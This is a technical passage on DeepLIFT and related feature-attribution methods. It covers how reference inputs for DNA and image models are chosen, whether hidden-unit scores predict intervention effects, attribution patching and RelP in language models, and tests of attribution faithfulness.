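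DNA has no obvious blank reference, because every position in a real sequence holds one of four letters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training*, used all zeros, explaining only that the literature suggests it. Kaplow, Banerjee and Foo (2022), in *Neural network modeling of differential binding between wild-type and mutant CTCF*, used a sequence of Ns, the symbol for an unknown letter. Their network encodes each N as four zeros, so the two references are the same.

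A reference of zeros wrongly gives a letter credit just for being there. Suppose the network adds 2 to its output whichever letter it finds at some position. The choice of letter makes no difference, but an A there still scores 2. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper avoided this by shifting the first layer's weights.

The reference can also use each letter's background frequency at every position. For their simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G. *EssTFNet*, a 2026 paper on predicting which human genes are essential, also builds its reference from background frequencies. With the simulated DNA's frequencies, the A in the example above gets 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4, while C and G get −0.4 each and T gets −0.6. The four scores correctly add up to zero, but someone who keeps only the score of the letter that is present would still report 1.4.

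Cho, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DARDN*, do keep only that score. They wanted to know what distinguishes sites where the protein CTCF binds only in cancer cells from its ordinary binding sites. Their reference was the average of 80% of the ordinary sites, position by position along 10,000 letters. That matches their question, but averaging thousands of sequences obscures any motif whose position varies. The network may respond quite differently to the average than to a real ordinary site. Scoring against a sample of ordinary sites and averaging the scores would match the question more closely.

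Many recent studies use shuffled copies of the sequence as the reference, keeping the frequency of each pair of neighbouring letters the same. *UniChrom* and *ETNet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which both predict contacts between distant stretches of DNA, explain that shuffling breaks up motifs but preserves the sequence's local composition. The scores therefore concentrate on motifs. If the network also responds to the overall share of G and C, most of that effect cancels because it is about the same for the sequence and its shuffles. That helps someone looking for motifs, but it gives an incomplete account of what the network uses.

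One shuffle isn't enough, because any letter that matches the original sequence scores zero. If the four letters are equally common, a single shuffle has about an 82% chance of matching at least one letter of a six-letter motif. *ChromBPNet*, which predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins, averages the scores from 20 shuffles. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* also uses 20, while *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* uses 100. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of references, so going from 20 to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.2 but takes five times the computation.

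Researchers can also use the rule about unchanged inputs to keep chosen positions from receiving credit. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* describes a model whose input contains masked stretches of Ns. For each sequence, the researchers made ten references by shuffling the real letters and copying the masked stretches unchanged, so the masked positions scored zero. They used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients with many references, but the same approach works for DeepLIFT. Without it, padding can differ from the reference and receive credit.

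### Eight references for one image classifier

Kakati and Puhan measured how much the reference matters for the smaller VMamba model. They explained 1,000 images with MambaLIFT, using eight kinds of reference, and compared each set of maps with those for the mean-colour reference. IoU₁₀, their second measure of agreement, is normally the overlap between the top 10% of pixels in two maps. The blur settings are in pixels.

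| Reference | Average change in class score | Rank correlation with the mean-colour map | IoU₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Light blur (5) | 5.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Medium blur (10) | 7.76 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Heavy blur (20) | 8.53 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| One noise image | 8.95 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Four noise images, scores averaged | 8.95 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

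The scores satisfied summation-to-delta with every reference. For mean colour, black, white and noise, they also summed to nearly the same total, as in the two-pixel network. But the scores divided that total very differently from one reference to another, and the black map barely correlated with the mean-colour map.

By comparison, when Kakati and Puhan changed the propagation rules in ways that preserved the total, the rank correlation with the original map never fell below 0.54. The choice of reference therefore seems to matter more than those rule changes. The comparison is rough, though, because the rule tests used four noise references and an adjusted rule for convolutions, while the reference tests used the ordinary Linear rule.

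The mean-colour map is only a common point of comparison, so the low correlations don't show that the black map is wrong. The reference that agrees best with the mean-colour map also depends on the measure, with four noise images closest by rank correlation and white closest by IoU₁₀.

With the light blur, the class score fell by only 5.28, so the blurred copy still contained much of the evidence the network used, and the scores don't account for that part.

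Averaging over four noise images instead of one raised the correlation with the mean-colour map from 0.26 to 0.39. If these rank correlations behave like ordinary correlations between equally noisy measurements, maps from two different noise images correlate at only about 0.3, and averaging over any number of noise images would raise the correlation with the mean-colour map to only about 0.5. Using enough noise images would remove the randomness that comes from which images are drawn, but noise and mean colour would still give different explanations.

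The reference also affects what we can conclude from the scores about the network's internal workings. On the first 250 images, the recurrent memory accounted for 30% of the change in class score with noise references, 10% with mean colour and 56% with heavy blur. However, the ranking of blocks by memory share was similar across the three kinds of reference, with rank correlations of at least 0.88. Claims about which blocks rely more on memory are therefore safer than claims about the percentage.

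Kakati and Puhan chose four noise references for their main experiments because these did best in a test on the same 1,000 images. The test replaces pixels with the mean colour, starting from the highest-ranked in one run and the lowest-ranked in another, and measures the gap between the resulting class scores, where larger is better. With their chosen convolution setting, MambaLIFT scored 4.10 with noise, 3.75 with mean colour and 3.74 with heavy blur.

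The choice of reference affected integrated gradients much more, with a score of 0.32 for mean colour and 2.52 for noise. A comparison of two attribution methods can therefore be mostly a comparison of their references. Choosing a reference by test score is a practical answer to the old problem of finding one from data, but the score doesn't show whether users want to compare their image with noise.

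### A real example instead of zeros

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) replaces the zero reference with a real example. Its models classify records of network traffic, whose features must follow rules. For instance, the largest packet can't be smaller than the average packet, and every record must have a protocol. A vector of zeros has no protocol, so it can't describe real traffic.

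The study gives a general reason, backed by a proof, to avoid such inputs. If two models behave identically on all traffic that obeys the rules, an explanation method that runs them only on such traffic must explain both in the same way. A method that also uses impossible inputs can explain them differently because of behaviour that never matters in practice. For DeepLIFT, the models' hidden activations must also be identical on valid traffic, since the scores depend on them.

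The new reference is the training record whose logit is closest to the decision threshold. Its logit is about equal to the threshold, so the scores add up to roughly the margin by which a record passes or misses the threshold. They therefore explain what moved the record away from the borderline.

| Average over four datasets | Zeros | Borderline training record |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the scores and the drop in output when top-ranked features are replaced | 0.51 | 0.54 |
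| Similarity of the scores before and after an attack | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| Time per explanation | 0.01 ms | 6.7 ms |

The first row hardly changed. The study gives no error bars, so a difference of 0.03 may be due to chance. The test also replaces features with their averages, which can break the same rules the new reference is meant to follow.

The second row compares a record's scores before and after an attacker slightly changes its features to fool the classifier and a repair step restores the rules. The scores became much more stable, but that isn't necessarily an improvement, because a good explanation should often change when the prediction changes. At a medium attack strength, the repaired attacks still fooled the classifier on 51.5% of the records it had originally classified correctly.

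Integrated gradients did worse on the first test after switching to the same kind of reference, falling from 0.57 to 0.43, although the study also changed its path. With the new reference, its scores had correlations above 0.9 with DeepLIFT's on three of the four datasets, probably partly because the two methods shared a reference.

When the reference is a single borderline record, the explanation also depends on which one is chosen. If it uses the same protocol as the record being explained, the protocol gets no credit, but with another borderline record it might get a lot. The study doesn't specify whether the protocols have to match or how to choose between equally close records.

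### Is any reference neutral?

A neutral reference can contain no information about the subject, like a blank image, have typical values, like an average, or leave the network undecided, like the borderline traffic record. These aims can conflict, and references that meet the same aim can still give different explanations. On VMamba, black, white, mean colour and noise references all lowered the class score by almost the same amount, but the resulting explanations credited different pixels.

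A reference can still suit a particular purpose. A black background makes sense for finding the strokes of a digit, and shuffled DNA makes sense for finding motifs. But with any single reference, features that match it get a contribution score of zero. Averaging over many references reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose which references to include.

Anyone publishing DeepLIFT scores should therefore report:

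- the exact reference values the network received, after any preprocessing
- how many references they used, how they generated them, and whether they averaged the scores or the inputs
- the network's output on the input and on each reference
- for DNA, whether a position's score includes the absent letters
- which features equalled their reference values and so scored zero automatically
- whether the main conclusion holds with a second reasonable reference

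The second reference is most useful if it differs from the first in the features that matter to the conclusion. For images, black and white make a good pair, because no pixel can match both.

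## Do scores for hidden units predict what happens when those units are changed?

A hidden unit's DeepLIFT score, its multiplier times its Δ, is the unit's share of the difference between the actual output and the reference output. The score may not match how far the output would fall if the unit went back to its reference value. To check this, the user runs the network on the actual input, overwrites the unit with its reference value, lets the later units recompute, and records how far the output falls.

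In the levelled-off network, the hidden unit h has a score of 1. Setting h back to its reference value lowers y from 1 to 0, so the effect is 1 as well.

Suppose two hidden units feed a product, y = ab, and both are 1 on the actual input and 0 on the reference. The product rule gives each unit a score of 0.5. But resetting either one to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1. The scores add up to 1, which is the change in y, while the effects add up to 2.

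Resetting one unit removes the whole interaction, but each unit's score includes only half of it, so the effect differs from the score by half of the interaction.

A score can even predict the wrong direction of change. If y = 3a + 2b − 4ab, with the same values of a and b, then y rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT assigns 3 − 2 = 1 to a and 2 − 2 = 0 to b. Although the positive score for a suggests that resetting a to 0 would lower y, doing so raises y from 1 to 2. The scores still add up to the total change in y, but that change comes from moving both units, and the intervention moves only a.

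Scores must match effects in two situations. If a layer feeds the output only through a weighted sum, its units can't interact, so each unit's score equals the effect of resetting it. Resetting all the units in a complete layer together returns the output to its reference value, so the sum of their scores equals the combined effect. Whether scores match effects for smaller groups of units in earlier layers is an open question.

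### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend integrated gradients to hidden units. The conductance of a hidden unit h is the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that passes through h:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

Both derivatives are taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′), as in ordinary integrated gradients. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. As α increases, each input changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂h/∂xᵢ is the rate at which h itself changes:

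Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

A program can therefore move the input in small steps, multiply the gradient at h by how far h moved in each step, and add up the results. The conductances in a complete layer sum to S(x) − S(x′).

Conductance can give a hidden unit a nonzero score even when the output has levelled off. In an example from Dhamdhere and colleagues, h = 2x and the output is the smaller of h and 1, with x = 1 and a reference of 0. (The paper prints "max", but only the minimum levels off as they describe.) The gradient at h = 2 is 0, but conductance is 1 because the output rises with h for the first half of the path. DeepLIFT also gives 1, and resetting h to its reference value of 0 lowers the output by 1.

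For y = ab, however, conductance gives each unit 0.5, just as DeepLIFT does, because both units move together along the path and share the interaction. If only a moves from its reference value to its actual value while b stays at 1, the same kind of average scores a at 1, which is exactly the effect of resetting it. So averaging a gradient can give either a share of the credit or the effect of an intervention, depending on which units move.

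### Two tests on image classifiers

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared these methods on the handwritten-digit network from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper. For each image, they took the 10% of units in a layer whose activations differed most from those for an all-black reference image and reset them together. They then compared the resulting change in the top class's logit, relative to the average logit, with the sum of the units' scores. The table gives the average absolute error.

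| Method | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in the fully connected layers | 422 | 146 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale everywhere | 454 | 255 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 458 | 256 |
| Gradient × Δ | 457 | 255 |

RevealCancel cut the error by 43% in the second layer but by only 7% in the first. The other three methods performed almost identically. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against concluding that gradient × Δ is generally as good as conductance, because gradient × Δ fails when outputs level off. DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds to run and conductance took 564, although conductance could have been batched more efficiently.

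Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters one at a time from a network that classifies photographs. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. On 100 images, they measured how well the scores of highly ranked filters correlated with the drop in the predicted class's logit.

| Score | Correlation with the effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
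| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Average gradient along the path, ignoring the size of the activation | 0.49 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

They argue that the test favours gradient × activation, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. That objection is fair if the goal is to share out credit, but this is the right test for predicting what removing a filter would do, and gradient × activation did better on it. Gradient × Δ can match the effect of a change, as in the product y = ab, where the gradient with respect to a is b = 1, so gradient × Δ gives the correct value of 1.

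Conductance did better on another test, which trained a new classifier on a few filters chosen by their scores. With five filters, the classifier's accuracy averaged over four tasks was 69% for filters chosen by conductance and 57% for those chosen by gradient × activation. With 20 filters, the averages were 88% and 84%. Removing the filters with the highest conductance together also changed the predicted class, and this took an average of only 3.7 filters out of 5,484.

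### Attribution patching in language models

Researchers who study language models have compared scores with interventions on a larger scale, though mostly without DeepLIFT. They usually use a second prompt as the reference instead of a neutral input. In one standard task, indirect object identification, the first prompt might be "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Anna". The second prompt swaps the names. Activation patching copies one component's activation from the second run into the first and measures how much the logit for "Anna" changes relative to the logit for "Tom".

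Each component needs its own run. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects from one gradient computation:

estimated effect of n = (n on the second prompt − n on the original prompt) · ∂L/∂n

L is the difference between the two logits, and the gradient comes from the original run. Apart from the sign, this formula is gradient × Δ for hidden units, so it can give zero to a unit whose effect has levelled off. For example, it gives zero to z, the input to the ReLU in the levelled-off network, even though resetting z lowers y by 1.

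Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. If δ is the change in a component's activation, the error is

true effect − estimated effect = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. The first term measures how much the slope changes along the patch. One might expect this to depend mainly on the component's own nonlinearity, but that local curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network (0.04). Most of the error came from how the later layers responded.

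For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, although it was 7th by true effect.

Adding the term ½ δᵀHδ usually helped. For GPT-2 on the name task, it lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five smaller steps lowered the error to 3%. For Pythia-410M, a single large step overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. The correction takes two backward passes for each component on each prompt, while an exact patch takes one forward pass, so measuring the effect should usually take less compute than correcting the estimate.

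Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, do measure some of the effects. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components tend to be wrong in the same direction. The method measures a representative sample of components exactly, shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and then uses the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time measuring only the components with the largest estimates. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from those components instead of a representative sample, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

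They also used errors from earlier prompts to correct averages over many prompts. This removed more than three quarters of the error on a fact-recall task in two models, but increased the error by 52% for one of the models on the name task. The corrected numbers estimate the effect of changing one component, not several at once.

Attribution patching can also work well in one model and fail in a similar one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies it to two models that control robots. The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects of real interventions in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, a difference that nobody could detect from the estimates alone.

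### Relevance patching

*RelP* multiplies the same difference in activation by a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation, rather than by the gradient, and needs no more passes than attribution patching. In the tests below, it holds the normalisation scale fixed, replaces the slope of each activation function with f(z)/z, and halves the gradient at any gated product. It uses the ordinary gradient through attention.

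The table shows how well the two estimates correlated with activation patching over 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. In each cell, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. MLP blocks are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
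|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

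RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and by a wide margin for most MLP outputs. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small. RelP was least accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which is a concern for using it on bigger models. A high correlation shows only that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, so they could all be too large by the same factor.

Unlike DeepLIFT, RelP isn't protected against outputs that have levelled off, because ρ depends only on the original prompt. Here are the scores for four hidden units in small networks, using DeepLIFT's sign convention. In the last two rows, a and b go from 0 on the reference to 1.

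| Hidden unit | Effect of resetting it | DeepLIFT | Conductance | Gradient × Δ | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h in the levelled-off network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z in the levelled-off network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a in y = ab | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a in y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At z = −1 a ReLU outputs 0, so f(z)/z is 0, the same as the gradient. For the product, RelP halves the gradient so that the scores add up to the correct total, but this makes it worse at predicting the effect of resetting *a* alone. Its good results on GPT-2 and Pythia can't come from the halving, because those models have no gates. They more likely come from RelP's handling of normalisation, which disrupts the linear approximation in the residual stream.

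*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tries a different improvement, taking the gradient halfway between the two activations. This estimate came close to the true effect at the point where the model reads out its answer. The paper also found that swapping a whole hidden state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. This result may help explain why methods that ignore changes in attention often do well, but it won't hold for every intervention. In the same experiments, swapping only a learned direction caused side effects largely by changing those weights.

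### Removing groups of high-scoring units

Researchers often use the scores to pick out a circuit, a small group of units that together produce some behaviour, and the group then has to be tested as a whole. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs. They then kept the top neurons and set the rest to their average activations. When the neurons were ranked with RelP, keeping about 200 recovered nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. RelP used one backward pass and usually did better than integrated gradients, which used ten.

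The choice of units matters as well as the choice of score. When Arora and colleagues used the outputs of each MLP block instead of the neurons inside it, they needed circuits about 100 times larger.

Two methods can each find important units but pick different ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares RelP with a form of integrated gradients on six tasks in five language models. The average rank correlation between the two methods' scores was only 0.36. For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical. The circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

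On most tasks, removing these circuits lowered accuracy more than removing random components of the same types, so the scores did find components that mattered. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits were found with integrated gradients, and by 5.4 points more when they were found with RelP. A component can have a high score, and a large effect when removed, because the model uses it for almost every task. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, though they varied a lot from one prompt to the next.

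Agreement can be much better at the top of a ranking. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B, and both had all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35. That study uses the scores to pick candidate neurons and then tests them with interventions, which seems the safest way to use such scores.

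### Credit and effect in VMamba

Kakati and Puhan ran the most direct test of DeepLIFT-style scores for internal mechanisms. For each block of the smaller VMamba model, they replaced one mechanism with its reference values, left the other computations unchanged, and measured how far the class logit fell. They then correlated these effects with MambaLIFT's scores for the same mechanisms.

| Mechanism replaced | Noise references | Mean colour | Heavy blur |
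|---|---|---|---|
| Content entering the state | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Content skipping the state | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Selection | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| The whole recurrent branch | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The content scores weakly predicted the effects of changes, and the selection and memory scores were useless for predicting them. Kakati and Puhan also replaced each of the three selection variables separately. With noise references, the correlation was 0.25 for τ but −0.16 for C.

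A bug doesn't explain this, because scores and effects agreed to within 0.14% when the reference was extremely close to the input and convolutions used the ordinary Linear rule. As the reference approaches the input, interactions between units shrink faster than the units' separate effects. For y = ab with both units at 1 and a reference of 0.99, a has a score of 0.00995 and an effect of 0.01, a gap of half a percent. With a reference of 0, the gap is 50%. Agreement for tiny changes is therefore little evidence of how well scores match effects when the reference is a blank or noisy image.

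Kakati and Puhan also removed memory from the whole network at once. They recomputed every scan so that a difference from the reference could enter the state but couldn't carry over to the next step. The table compares the resulting fall in the logit with memory's share of the credit on the same 250 images, both as percentages of the total change in the logit.

| | Noise references | Mean colour | Heavy blur |
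|---|---|---|---|
| Share credited to memory | 30% | 10% | 56% |
| Fall in the logit when memory is removed | −29% | −25% | 15% |

With noise references, memory gets 30% of the credit for raising the logit, yet removing it raised the logit further. The same happens with a in y = 3a + 2b − 4ab. Memory interacts with the other mechanisms, and removing it gives them a combination of values that occurs in neither the actual run nor the reference run. Kakati and Puhan found evidence of such interactions within single blocks, where the effect of replacing the whole recurrent branch differed by 0.54 to 0.93 logits from the sum of the effects of replacing its parts.

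The share credited to memory partly predicted the effect of removing it, with a correlation of 0.42 to 0.45 across images. But even if memory accounts for 30% of the difference, the difference wouldn't necessarily be 30% smaller without it. MambaLIFT's sums support the claim about how much memory accounts for, given its reference and its rules for dividing interactions. Finding out how much smaller the difference would be requires an intervention, and the result also depends on what replaces the memory.

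### Scores for layers and concepts

Some recent methods assign scores to larger or more abstract parts of a network. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, asks at which layer a language model arrives at its next word. The method applies the model's final readout to the hidden state after each chosen layer, as though the model ended there, and gets a probability for the word. A layer's score is the increase in this probability since the previous chosen layer:

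score of layer L = p(readout after L) − p(readout after the layer before L)

The scores add up to the total change because each intermediate probability cancels. Conductance instead divides the total change among the units of a single layer. Nguyen derives the scores from integrated gradients, but with the default settings they reduce to these subtractions, which can be done without computing a gradient.

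In an example with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the answer "Hanoi" takes two tokens, and the last layer has a score of 0.59 for the second one. Removing that layer wouldn't necessarily lower the token's probability by 0.59. An early layer with a low score may still be important, because the method ignores everything a hidden state does through later attention and MLP blocks. Nguyen advises against using the method to measure a layer's total causal effect, and proposes testing whether high-scoring layers are the ones whose removal hurts most, but doesn't run the test.

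Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, start from a guarantee about interventions and use DeepLIFT only afterwards. They call each unit in an image classifier's last hidden layer a concept, whether or not it means anything to a person. The method looks for a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the prediction. If these units keep their values, the predicted class stays the same whatever values the other units take, and removing any one concept from the set would break this guarantee.

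Suppose the predicted class leads its only rival by 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − 0.5, and every unit lies between 0 and 1. On the actual input, h₁ and h₂ are 1 and h₃ is 0. If h₁ stays at 1, the lead is smallest when h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 1, and it is still 0.5. So h₁ is enough to guarantee the prediction. With a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT gives h₂ a score of 1, and resetting h₂ to 0 does reduce the lead by 1, but h₂ isn't needed for that guarantee.

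The calculation is exact because the last layer is a weighted sum and its inputs have known limits. Most networks use ReLUs, whose outputs have no upper limit. For these, Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating limits from data, which gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. Searching in a different order can also produce a different minimal set.

The method then uses DeepLIFT or integrated gradients to trace the selected concepts back to pixels and draws a heatmap. The guarantee doesn't extend to the heatmap, because it applies only while the selected hidden units keep their values, and changing pixels outside the highlighted area could change those values.

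## Do the scores follow the model better than plain gradients do?

A trained network has no list of correct attributions to check DeepLIFT against. When a map marks an odd part of an image, the method may be wrong or the network may have relied on that part, and Ancona and colleagues point out that these two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. Judging maps by eye adds bias, because people prefer explanations that match their expectations, and the network may not work the way they expect. With simulated data, such as DNA with planted GATA1 and TAL1 motifs, researchers know which motifs they planted, but the network may have learned to use something else.

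The available tests are therefore indirect. Most of them compare DeepLIFT with gradient×input instead of the bare gradient.

### Erasing pixels from digits

Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify the pixels that make a network classify a digit as, for example, an 8 rather than a 3. They ranked the pixels by their score for 8 minus their score for 3. They then erased the highest-ranked pixels with positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the network's output shifted from 8 towards 3. They used 1,000 test images of the original digit and a network with 99.2% accuracy.

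DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule moved the preference the most. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, and using 10 points along the path instead of 5 made no difference. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that levelled-off outputs and sudden thresholds are uncommon on these digits. The blank gradient maps that Raskutti and colleagues found for confident digits came from saturation in the final layer, which a score for the logit avoids, so they don't contradict this. Guided backpropagation did badly, perhaps because it discards the negative values that show what counts against a class.

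DeepLIFT's advantage here depended on the RevealCancel rule, so someone using a library that has only the Rescale rule can't count on it. The comparison with a reference doesn't explain the advantage, since integrated gradients makes the same comparison and gained nothing from it.

The test can also only remove strokes, because it erases pixels by turning them black. Black is the reference value, so background pixels score zero. The test therefore suits changing an 8 into a 3 but not the reverse, which requires adding strokes.

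### Predicting the effect of removing several inputs

Ancona and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on a ranking. A method satisfies their test, Sensitivity-n, if every set of n inputs has scores that add up to the fall in the output when those inputs are all set to zero. Summation-to-delta with a reference of zeros is the special case where n is the total number of inputs. In the levelled-off network with both inputs at 1, a method can pass for one n and fail for another.

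| | One input removed | Both inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in y | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of gradient×input scores | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of DeepLIFT scores | 0.5 | 1 |

No pair of scores can match both columns, because the first requires each score to be 0 and the second requires them to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

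They therefore measured how close each method comes. For each n from 1 to about 80% of the inputs, they drew 100 random sets of n inputs from each example and correlated the summed scores with the actual fall in the output. They averaged the correlations over about 1,000 examples per dataset.

Removing one input at a time, which is exact for n = 1, was best at finding the few most important inputs, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for effects that involve many inputs. They saw the same trade-off on a single picture of a 0. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, where one pixel hardly matters but many together do, and one-at-a-time removal didn't. When they erased pixels in order of score, the one-at-a-time ranking changed the output more for about the first 20 pixels, and the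 integrated gradients ranking changed it more after that.

Gradient×input did well in some of these tests. On one digit network, its scores matched the effects of removing inputs one at a time better than those of the other gradient-based methods did. On a shallow network for film reviews, which behaved almost linearly, every method did equally well. On Inception V3, a large photograph classifier, all the gradient-based methods, including DeepLIFT, were poor at predicting whether an input raised or lowered the output.

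DeepLIFT handles products poorly, which spoiled its scores for the recurrent network. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (3, 2) with a reference of zeros, the output is 4, but their version of DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 4, for a total of 8.

Removing random pixels is an unusual way to alter a photograph, though. The gaps are scattered over the whole picture, so the main object may stay recognisable. Correlation also ignores scale, so scores that were all twice too large would correlate just as well.

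### Replacing pixels on VMamba

In 2026, Kakati and Puhan ran a larger comparison on 1,000 new photographs. They used the same pixel test they had used to choose their noise references, again replacing pixels with the mean colour. In this test, a larger gap between the two replacement orders is better. One of the methods they compared, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

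| Method | Smaller model | Larger model | Images with a positive result, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 | 49.9% |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | −0.06 | 51.1% |
| Integrated gradients, mean colour | 0.42 | 0.49 | 58.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 1.36 | 1.07 | 80.1% |
| Integrated gradients, four noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 | 97.2% |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 | 99.7% |
| MambaLIFT, four noise references | 4.16 | 3.81 | 99.8% |

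Gradient×input was barely better than a random ranking on the smaller model and no better on the larger one. This result is the clearest evidence that a DeepLIFT-style method can follow a modern network much better than a plain gradient.

But MambaLIFT differs from gradient×input in several ways, and not all of them come from DeepLIFT. For example, its rule for convolutions comes from layer-wise relevance propagation. Kakati and Puhan also tried MambaLIFT without that rule, on the separate images they used to choose settings.

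| Method, smaller model | Mean-colour reference | Four noise references |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 2.52 |
| MambaLIFT, ordinary Linear rule | 2.05 | 2.79 |
| MambaLIFT, borrowed rule | 3.75 | 4.10 |

With noise references and the ordinary Linear rule, MambaLIFT was 0.27 ahead of integrated gradients. The borrowed rule added another 1.31, which was most of the final lead. The same kind of rule raised MambaLRP from 1.89 to 3.85.

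The mean-colour column allows a fairer comparison with gradient×input, because both methods then use a reference of zero. DeepLIFT's own rules scored 2.05 on these images, against 0.12 for gradient×input on the test images. That is a large improvement even allowing for the different images, and DeepLIFT achieved it without the borrowed rule or the noise.

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP is less secure. With mean-colour replacement, it was 0.28 on the smaller model (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35) and 0.09 on the larger one. Kakati and Puhan repeated the test with the same maps but replaced each pixel with its value in a blurred copy of the image. They had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 0.10 as negligible. On the smaller model, the repeat showed only that MambaLIFT was not worse than MambaLRP by more than 0.10, while on the larger model the two methods were equivalent within that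 margin. MambaLIFT still led integrated gradients with the same noise references by about 1 or more on both models.

These numbers also don't measure whether the signs of the scores are right. Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels by the size of the score, so pixels with large negative scores ranked high alongside those that supported the class. Using new images prevents overfitting to particular photographs, but settings chosen with this test are still tuned to this way of measuring.

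### Randomising the network's weights

A map that explains a network's prediction should change if the network changes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checking whether the map changes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied this check to many methods that pass their own score, instead of the gradient, back through the layers. They used 200 images and three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both widely used image classifiers.

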